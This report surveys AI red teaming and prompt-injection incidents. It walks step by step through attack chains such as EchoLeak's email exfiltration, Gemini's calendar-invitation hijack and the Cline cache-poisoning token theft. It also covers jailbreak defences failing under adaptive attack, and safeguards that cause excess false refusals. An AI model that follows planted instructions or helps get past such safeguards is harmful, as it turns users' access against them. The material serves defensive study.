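The search attack and the contest shared 29 scenarios. Each scenario had at least one person who succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Automated attacks can be much cheaper than a contest. The contest's prizes cost about $500 per challenge, excluding the organisers' time. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a system that develops jailbreak strategies automatically. Two runs cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours, and testing the results on another model cost $1 to $3. The comparison is rough because the two projects attacked different things.

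In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, did far better than people. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it by self-play. It earned rewards for hijacking other models, which earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks. GPT-Red can try an attack on its target, read the response and revise the attack before submitting a final version.

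The researchers tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's accompanying post, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that it found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the contestants when it wrote a single attack without practising on the target, and did better when it could practise.

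Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack. The test gave both sides scenarios that someone else had designed. Training GPT-Red also took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, so most companies and most criminals could not train a similar system.

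GPT-Red also worked outside the simulated tasks. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

### Defences that partly held

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attacks on the new model in the same contest scenarios. None of the human contestants' original attacks worked on GPT-5.6. The model did less well on some attacks and scenarios that the researchers had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of them. OpenAI says that the training did not affect the model's normal capabilities and that it tested whether the model refused legitimate requests, but its post gives no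 figures for either.

This is strong evidence that training can stop a capable attacker, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, the same attacker that later tested it. A different or stronger attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that the attacker's strength matters a great deal. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents work in eight teams, sharing notes and their best attempts. Each agent could test 20 injections per scenario, for a total of 320. The agents tried to make the target model take a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording health readings while it was booking a tutor. The researchers chose harmless goals to measure whether a model ignores planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises something dangerous.

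Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attack. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack against itself, it withstood 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 attempts in 66. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each withstood the attack in only one scenario.

These results probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' external defences, and a model might resist a harmful instruction more firmly than a harmless one. They also stopped at the first success without checking that the attack would work again. In a smaller test, they used AgentDojo's malicious goals and left the usual defences on. A weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. That test changed too many conditions at once to show which protected the model.

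Experiments on jailbreak defences have also found partial protection, sometimes with serious drawbacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports a test with 100 kinds of harmful request. Under fixed attacks, the defence reduced the number of kinds the model answered from 33 to 11, or by two-thirds. Under adaptive attacks, the number fell from 72 to 48, or by one-third. Hiding the model's replies from the attacker made only a modest difference, and an attacker who never saw them still succeeded on 41.

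The layered defence made the models refuse many more harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% for a Qwen model and from 8% to 25.6% for a Llama model. A much simpler defence, which reminds the model to behave responsibly, gave less protection overall but a better trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests. On Qwen, attack success fell by 11.7 percentage points for each extra point of false refusals with the reminder, compared with 2.9 points with the layered defence.

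Other researchers look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. One such defence, JBShield, had a reported attack success rate of 0%. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an adaptive attack that raised the rate to as much as 53.4% on Llama 3 8B, and proposes a replacement. The strongest attack on the replacement succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports a similar success on the older Llama 2. At most 19% of adaptive attacks both worked and escaped its detector, compared with an average of 74% for earlier detectors. In both projects, the same people designed the new defence and the attacks on it. JBShield's first results also looked good, but it did worse when someone else attacked it.

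A type of defence that withstands testing can also fail against later attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that human testers had found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype filters. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) then reported a fully automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against filters of this kind.

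Limiting an agent's actions still looks promising. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with a cheap adaptive attack. PIGuard, which had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, failed against 28% of the adaptive ones, but some defences built into the system around the model still gave protection. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that researchers have mostly tested such defences on fixed attacks, so confidence in them may be premature.

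### Using the results to test a product

A company reading these studies needs to know what each success rate measures. In the human contest, people eventually beat every challenge, although on some models about 99% of their submissions failed. Their eventual success matters more if an attacker can practise cheaply and needs to succeed only once, while the failure rate matters more if each attempt is expensive or likely to alert the company. Attackers can often practise without the victim seeing, as GPT-Red did with the simulated vending machine, and anyone can open an account with a public chatbot.

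Results also depend on how attacks are scored. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, a language model judged whether each injection would succeed. When it predicted success against Qwen3-4B, it was right only 52.3% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacking model could get high scores against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited the scoring system without showing a real weakness in the defence. They therefore checked their reported attacks by hand.

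A successful attack proves that a defence can fail under the conditions of the test, but a failed attack proves much less, because another attacker might have succeeded. Neither result shows how many people will attack a product or how much harm they will do if they get through, so estimating those risks requires evidence from products in use. Even a success rate can give equal weight to an injection that books the wrong meeting and one that empties a bank account.

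A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a company's product is safe. A more useful test lets attackers study the defence and keep trying, and measures how many legitimate tasks the product still completes. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to keep using human testers and to tell the testers exactly which defences they face. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest repeating the tests whenever a stronger attacking model becomes available, even if the product has not changed.

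## Incidents and flaws in products already in use

Evidence from products in use varies in strength. Researchers who demonstrate a flaw on a live product prove that an attack is possible, while exploitation by attackers also proves that somebody had the motive and skill to carry it out. Products can also fail without an attacker, for example by giving false information in reply to an ordinary question.

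Published accounts often blur these differences. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit, meaning that the victim does not have to open a file or follow a link. Kundu's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* calls it an attack, although only researchers are known to have used it.

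### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security warned Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how his team did it:

1. The email had to pass a classifier that looks for prompt injections. The team worded the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let them through.
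2. Copilot had to retrieve the email when the user asked a question. The team wrote a long email with sections on common workplace topics, such as leave and staff training, and repeated the instructions in each one. Questions on many subjects then brought up some part of it.
3. The instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information available to it and add it to a web address. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter missed some less common ways of writing them.
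4. The user might never click a link, so the team made Copilot produce an image, which a browser fetches automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved sites. One of these, part of its Teams chat service, would fetch an outside address on request, and so passed the stolen information to the attacker's server.

The email also said that nobody should refer to it, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source. The victim only had to ask Copilot a work question.

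EchoLeak combined a weakness of language models with conventional web flaws. Copilot acted as a confused deputy, using an employee's access to carry out a stranger's instructions, and the link filter and the list of approved sites failed in ways familiar from ordinary software. Like GitLab's flaw, EchoLeak received a catalogue number (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

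Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw, while GitLab fixed its password reset flaw in 22 days. The Decoder reports that Microsoft released a first fix in April but that new problems appeared in May. Aim Security published its findings only after Microsoft had dealt with these problems. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. The company said the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia mentions no reward.

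A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find private data in the inbox, put it in a web address and visit that address. The agent visited the address from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and employer might have had no record of the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

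### Calendar invitations that controlled Gemini

Google's Gemini assistant can read a user's calendar and email, operate smart-home devices and, on Android phones, open other apps. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hijacked it by putting instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. They used the live product but attacked only their own accounts.

Gemini has a central model that plans the work and several agents with their own tools, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. Only the central model can start an agent, and agents do not share their working text. These rules should have stopped a malicious calendar entry from reaching the home agent, but each agent sends its output to the central model. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned the malicious entry's title, and the central model followed the instructions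 in it.

Those instructions told Gemini to wait until the user said something like "thanks". When the user did, the central model started the home agent, which opened the windows or switched on the boiler. The delay bypassed the ban on agents starting one another, because the home agent was started by the central model. Other invitations made an Android phone join a Zoom call and stream video of the user, or open a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings.

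Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios and rate ten as high risk or worse. The evidence for the 14 is uneven. They rely on another researcher's demonstration for the scenario of planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, and they infer that a self-spreading worm would be possible because they were able to steal email data. The attacker needs the victim's email address, and some calendar settings block invitations from strangers, though not from a colleague or former partner.

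The researchers reported the attacks through Google's bounty programme on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. By late June, Google had told them that Gemini would ask the user to confirm more sensitive actions, handle suspicious links more strictly and use a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in a statement, although the researchers had filmed them working. It also paid a bounty, according to Expert Insights' *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*.

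Google tested the fixes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. But in January 2026, the security company Miggo described another calendar attack that got past the fixes. Android Authority reports that Google then added more protections.

### The theft of Cline's publishing token

The best-documented malicious exploitation of an agent in 2026 involved Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. Users report problems with Cline by opening "issues" on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read and sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine that hosted it.

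The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. In *Clinejection*, he explains how an attacker could get from an issue's title to control of Cline's releases:

1. The title tells the agent to install a software package before it continues. A script in the package runs during installation, so the model has no chance to inspect it.
2. The agent's job has few permissions, so the attacker's code cannot change Cline's product directly. But the job shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with another job that publishes a test version of Cline every night.
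3. The code fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes older files to make room, and the code puts altered files in their place.
4. The nightly job loads the altered files, which send the attacker the tokens, or digital keys, that Cline uses to publish software. The same tokens can publish the main version.

Khan tried the injection on a copy of Cline's project, and it worked every time. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, then wrote to Cline again by email and to its chief executive on X, but nobody acted on the report. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

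By then someone else had probably broken in. Nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February, leaving traces typical of a tool that Khan had released to demonstrate cache attacks. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to hold working Cline tokens. Cline replied that it had replaced them all. In its *Post-mortem*, Cline admits that it had deleted the wrong token for npm, a service from which programmers install software. On 17 February an intruder used the still-active token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

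The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may differ. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without the user's consent. Cline says OpenClaw is legitimate software and the intruder took no user data, but the intruder could have used the same token to send malicious code to the same people. Neither Khan nor Cline mentions a reward, and Cline began creating a formal process for security reports only after the incident.

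The attacker probably got in through the prompt injection, though Khan was not certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* identifies an issue with a malicious title that the attacker had copied from Khan's public test project. If that is right, the attacker got the method from a researcher's demonstration while the flaw was still unfixed.

### Attempts and unclear cases

Other evidence of malicious use in 2026 is of attempted attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. According to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), criminals are developing tools for such attacks. These findings are good evidence of intent, but they do not show that any agent has paid. Researchers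 still carry out most of the known successful attacks. In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

In December, Alibaba Cloud was found to be sending such instructions to its own customers' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose routine requests to the Chinese cloud provider came back with a block of text addressed to his agent. In it, the company asked for his login name, his internet address, and the agent's task and instructions. This was indirect prompt injection by a supplier the customer had chosen to trust. Alibaba Cloud said the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending prompts of this kind. The developer supplied none of the information, and nobody has shown that another agent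 did.

### What the incident records contain

Many recorded failures involve no attacker. The AI Incident Database, which lists the Cline incident as *Incident 1680*, also has a 2022 entry on DALL-E Mini, an image generator whose pictures reportedly reinforced gender and racial stereotypes. Journalists, users and researchers submit reports to this public database, and editors review them.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) used the database to compare public incidents with the flaws that AI vendors and security researchers focus on. It began with 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024 and kept the 320 that involved vendors in its sample. Two kinds of content-safety problem made up 41% of these incidents, with discrimination and toxic content at 26% and misinformation at 15%. Only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. A further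 25% of incidents concerned safety failures and limitations of AI systems, and 11% concerned privacy.

Vendors' policies and academic papers gave more attention to technical flaws. More than half of the papers from four leading security conferences covered topics such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes), poisoned training data and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, but model theft and adversarial examples accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

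Content safety was the largest group of public incidents in the comparison by Piao and colleagues, at 41% or 47% depending on the grouping, though they describe it as most incidents. The comparison includes older forms of AI, such as recommendation systems, and ends before EchoLeak, the Gemini attacks and the Cline theft.

The mismatch does not prove that vendors and researchers have the wrong priorities, because security conferences select papers on technical attacks, while the database depends heavily on press reports. Piao and colleagues warn that the database may overrepresent misinformation, which is made to attract attention and is often politically newsworthy. Technical flaws may be missing because a company fixed them quietly or nobody noticed the attacker. A count of incidents also gives the same weight to an offensive picture and a stolen database.

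The records also do not count how often people use each product, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions in the incidents, which could mean that its products fail more often, that more people use them, or that journalists write about them more.

### Why few known attacks is weak evidence of safety

Nassi and colleagues say that many people in the industry consider attacks on AI products a low risk, partly because so few have occurred outside research. This argument has some merit, because criminals have had years to use prompt injection and victims usually notice when money disappears. If agents were making large unauthorised payments every day, some victims would probably have complained publicly.

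Data theft is easier to miss. EchoLeak hid its source from the user, and ShadowLeak sent data out from OpenAI's servers. A company that discovers a theft may prefer not to disclose it, and outsiders cannot easily check a vendor's claim that no customers were affected. The public record of the Cline case is unusually good because Khan kept watching the project after reporting the flaw and Cline later published its own investigation. All five reports in the database entry come from Khan, Cline or security companies.

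Suppose attackers succeed 200 times in a year, and each success independently has a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 1,000 successes, it falls below one in 20,000. Under these assumptions, a year without public incidents would be strong evidence against thousands of successful attacks but weak evidence against one or two hundred. Nobody knows the real chance of a successful attack becoming public, and for silent data theft it could be much lower than 1%.

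Past safety is also a poor guide when products change. Cline's flaw did not exist until the company let an agent read text from strangers and run commands. Attackers may have ignored earlier assistants because hijacking them brought little profit, but they may take an interest once assistants can spend money or publish software.

### Which flaws testing could have caught

Microsoft had good reason to look for a flaw like EchoLeak before Aim Security found it. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. A malicious email made Copilot collect private data and hide it in a link, though the user still had to click the link. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Testers who knew this history could have tried every way to make Copilot's answers send data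 outside the company, which would have required testing the whole product and not only the model. They might still have missed the route through Teams, which Aim Security found only after searching through the approved services.

Testing could plausibly have caught the main weakness in Gemini too. Greshake and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and a tester could have checked whether text from a stranger's invitation could operate a household device without the user's approval. Testers would have been less likely to find every wording that worked. Google tested many variations after the first report, and Miggo still found another attack that worked.

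Some flaws may appear only when a company changes the model. In April 2025 the security company Tenable (2025) reported that Gemini could leak saved personal details, such as a user's name and location, through a link. Google paid a bounty six days later and reduced the immediate risk by returning to an earlier version of the model. This suggests the newer version had introduced or worsened the problem. If so, repeating old attacks before each update might have exposed it.

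Cline's flaw was probably the easiest to prevent. A reviewer only had to notice that strangers could write to an agent that could run commands, which required no clever prompt. In its post-mortem, Cline compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands on its machine. Testing the agent would not have prevented the later mistake with the npm token, however. Cline had relied on npm's management page, which wrongly showed that no active tokens remained. It now confirms that an old token has stopped working.

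## Reports of adversarial testing before launch

Finding a flaw before launch is usually worth more to a company than finding the same flaw afterwards. Four premises support this claim:

1. Attackers get a new product at the same moment as its users, and it can spread quickly. Developers downloaded the altered version of Cline about 4,000 times in eight hours.
2. Fixes can be slow or partial. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, and another calendar attack got past Google's first fixes to Gemini.
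3. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them.
4. Tools increase the damage. A jailbroken chatbot gives a bad answer, but a hijacked agent can send email, spend money or publish software.

A company that runs a product on its own servers can sometimes correct a coding mistake in a day, but the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot patch the copies. Users of open-weight models can also cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. Testing such a model's refusals before release therefore achieves little. The developer needs to know what the model can do without them, because its main options are to leave dangerous material out of the training data or to keep the weights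 private.

### The economics of launching early

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) offers an economic defence of early release, using a model of a software company that decides when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it later. Writing a patch costs about the same for ten customers as for ten million, and sending it out costs almost nothing, whereas a carmaker must pay to repair every car. A software company with a large market therefore has an incentive to release early, with more bugs, and patch afterwards.

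In the version published in 2006, *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases a product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, so customers wait for something they could already be using. The 2003 version also covers two competing companies. The one whose product is worth more to customers launches earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and spends more on patches.

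This argument works best when a patch fully removes the bug and the people it harms are the customers who wanted the product early. Neither is certain with a language model. A new filter may stop only some wordings of an attack, and a jailbreak that helped someone make a weapon would harm people who had never used the product.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards to be overcautious so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A weaker model answers whenever the safeguards trigger, which happened in under 5% of sessions, including some with harmless requests. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms as quickly as it could. Fixing them was safer to postpone because false alarms annoy users but do much less harm than mistakes that help attackers.

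This example uses invented figures to show how a company might decide whether a test is worth running. Suppose a new assistant has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and testing would find that flaw 60% of the time. Dealing with the flaw costs $1 million before launch and $20 million afterwards.

| Situation | Probability | Cost without testing | Cost with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious flaw | 90% | $0 | $0 |
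| A flaw that testing would find | 6% | $20m | $1m |
| A flaw that testing would miss | 4% | $20m | $20m |
| Average | | $2m | $0.86m |

Testing saves $1.14 million on average, before counting its own cost. In general the saving is:

p × d × (A − B)

Here p is the chance of a flaw, d is the share of flaws that testing finds, A is the cost of dealing with a flaw after launch, and B is the cost of dealing with it before launch. The company must weigh this saving against the testers' fees and the cost of delay. If each week of delay costs the company $300,000 in profit, a four-week test that holds up the launch costs more than it saves. The same test might be worthwhile if the company ran it during development.

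The answer also depends on how well fixes work and who pays for failures. If a repair before launch works only half the time, and the flaw costs $20 million later when the repair fails, the average saving falls to $540,000. If repairs work but the company bears only $5 million of the $20 million, with users and other victims bearing the rest, the company saves $240,000 on average while society as a whole saves $1.14 million. The company would therefore turn down a $500,000 test that was worth having for society. This gives governments a reason to take an interest, and it runs counter to the finding that a monopolist waits too long.

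Real companies don't know p or d. Test reports could help them estimate d, but the reports mostly describe what testers found, and the flaws testers missed are discovered only later, if at all.

### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

The longest public record comes from Microsoft, which set up an AI red team in 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The testers start with a harm that could occur in real use, then look for ways to cause it. They act as ordinary users as well as attackers.

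Because the testers are staff, they can examine a whole product, not only its model. In one case, an attacker could gain access to internal systems by uploading a malicious video, because the product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The flaw did not involve a language model, so testing the model alone would have missed it.

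The testers also found that one model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when they wrote the request on a picture. In another operation, they used prompts in a less widely used language to find the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted an injection that made the product write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all of these prompts by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that simple methods like these often work as well as attacks that use gradients, and that real attackers are more likely to try them.

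The team also looks for failures that don't involve an attacker. To test an image generator for gender bias, the testers asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times, because the results vary, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

Microsoft's red team finds flaws, and each product's developers fix them. The company repeatedly attacked and repaired its small Phi-3 language models until they resisted a wide range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect any such process to finish. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

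The paper is good evidence that testing finds serious flaws of many kinds, but it doesn't report how many flaws were found or fixed, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. It was published in January 2025, the same month Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak. Despite years of testing experience, Microsoft had released an assistant that an attacker could use against its user by sending one email.

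### OpenAI's outside testers

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI plans a round of testing by outsiders. Staff first decide which harms to look for, who might cause them and who could suffer. They then choose testers, give them a version of the product and written instructions, and ask them to record each prompt, the response and how serious the result seems.

These campaigns have changed products before launch. Testers of DALL-E 2 got past the block on sexual images by asking for innocent things that looked similar, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then developed safeguards and a test that detects when the model's voice differs from the approved voices.

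OpenAI also tries to keep testers' findings useful after the testing ends. Testers of its image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these subjects, the company used GPT-4 to write many variations of the testers' prompts, and turned them into an automatic test that it could easily repeat.

But a weakness that testers find can remain after launch. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in forms such as Base64. OpenAI responded by studying whether one model could hide a message for another to read. After launch, Wei and colleagues still got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests written in Base64.

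Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of adversarial testing. Campaigns are expensive, and their results go out of date as the product changes. Reading disturbing material can harm testers, and seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer on a subject such as biology is dangerous.

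### Government testers and ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a user's behalf. The US and UK governments both tested it, with different access and at different times, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used early access to an OpenAI agent to learn how it worked, then attacked the released version. It found two conventional software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because the product's other protections blocked them. CAISI got past those protections about half the time by combining the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent. An attacker could then have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business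 day.

Earlier testing had therefore missed a serious flaw in a product that was already public. The quick repair weakens the claim that fixes are always slow, at least for conventional flaws in software the company runs itself.

In May 2025, before the launch, AISI started looking for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biology safeguards, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round so that AISI could attack them again.

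AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI retrained some classifiers and corrected settings that had let harmful material pass without triggering moderation. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. On the public service, those warnings would probably have led to a ban. This is stronger evidence of improvement than a list of repaired flaws, because AISI kept attacking the repaired system and found it harder to break.

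In addition to AISI's testing, OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns against its biological safeguards. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts against ChatGPT Agent, that 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, and that OpenAI wrote fixes before launch. None of this testing targeted the kind of flaw that CAISI later found, so the hours are weak evidence about the security of the whole product.

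Most public details about these tests come from the companies being tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI found security problems, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the specifics. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also refers readers to those posts.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes

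AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so the work needed to find one is more informative than whether one exists. In two tests of biological safeguards, on leading systems released six months apart, an AISI expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, where a publicly known attack worked, and more than seven hours for the later one, which required a new attack.

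This is progress, but the evidence comes from two systems in one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to find, and that some recent systems still failed against basic, widely known attacks. More capable models were not reliably safer either. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer put into them.

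Seven hours of expert work is a modest barrier. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, it would cost about $1,000. A novice would need far longer and might be banned before succeeding, but if an expert published the jailbreak, others could use it without repeating the work.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four public models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When researchers tested the models under identical conditions in July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. An attacker can choose the weakest product, so one company's careful testing protects the public less when a rival's equally capable model is cheap to break.

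SC Media reports that AISI was able to jailbreak the final launch version of Fable 5 despite the model's result. AISI took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it could make the model take several harmful steps with tools, but it did not get the model to complete a long malicious task. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had limited time to test and was still adapting its methods to long tasks.

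### What recent system cards report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which also describe a model's abilities and safeguards. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic reports internal and external red teaming of the protections against cyber misuse. When classifiers detect a cyber request to Fable 5, they pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed about as well as that model on cyber tests.

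According to the September 2026 card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. But the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds a product on the same model with a different system prompt may not get that benefit, and would need to run its own tests.

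OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI says it also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and attacked the model with its newest automated red-teaming systems.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. The test measured ability rather than safeguards, but it means that even as refusals increase, a successful jailbreak of such a model could now help an attacker much more than before.

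System cards leave out important information about how secure a product is once its known vulnerabilities are fixed. After ChatGPT Agent launched, AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that red teamers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, which left readers unable to tell how hard it would be to find new ones. A company could provide this information by having new testers attack the repaired version and publishing how long they took to find a vulnerability. OpenAI's repeated rounds with AISI came close to this, but the number of hours was not published.

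Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and announced its second update that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Outsiders who want to check system cards often have only the documents themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were, but did not test the models.

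### Whether red teaming is for show

Some critics doubt that the term "red teaming" is defined well enough to reassure anyone. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research literature, and found basic questions unsettled, including what red teaming covers and what role it should play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but object to presenting it as an answer to every risk, which they say can "verge on security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little. They propose a list of questions to guide future exercises.

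The developers partly agree with this paper. Ahmad and colleagues cite it when they write that red teaming alone is "not a panacea", and they call for someone outside the company to set thresholds for acceptable risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues answer the complaint about definitions by separating red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark compares models by running the same prepared questions on each, but it covers only harms its designers already knew about. A red team works on one product and can discover new kinds of harm.

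OpenAI has also acted on testers' findings, which counters the charge that the exercises are only for show. Testers found a way around DALL-E 2's block on sexual images and several gaps in the company's biological safeguards, and both findings led it to act. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined flaws in the model with flaws in ordinary software, so it tested the system around the model, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticizes exercises for neglecting.

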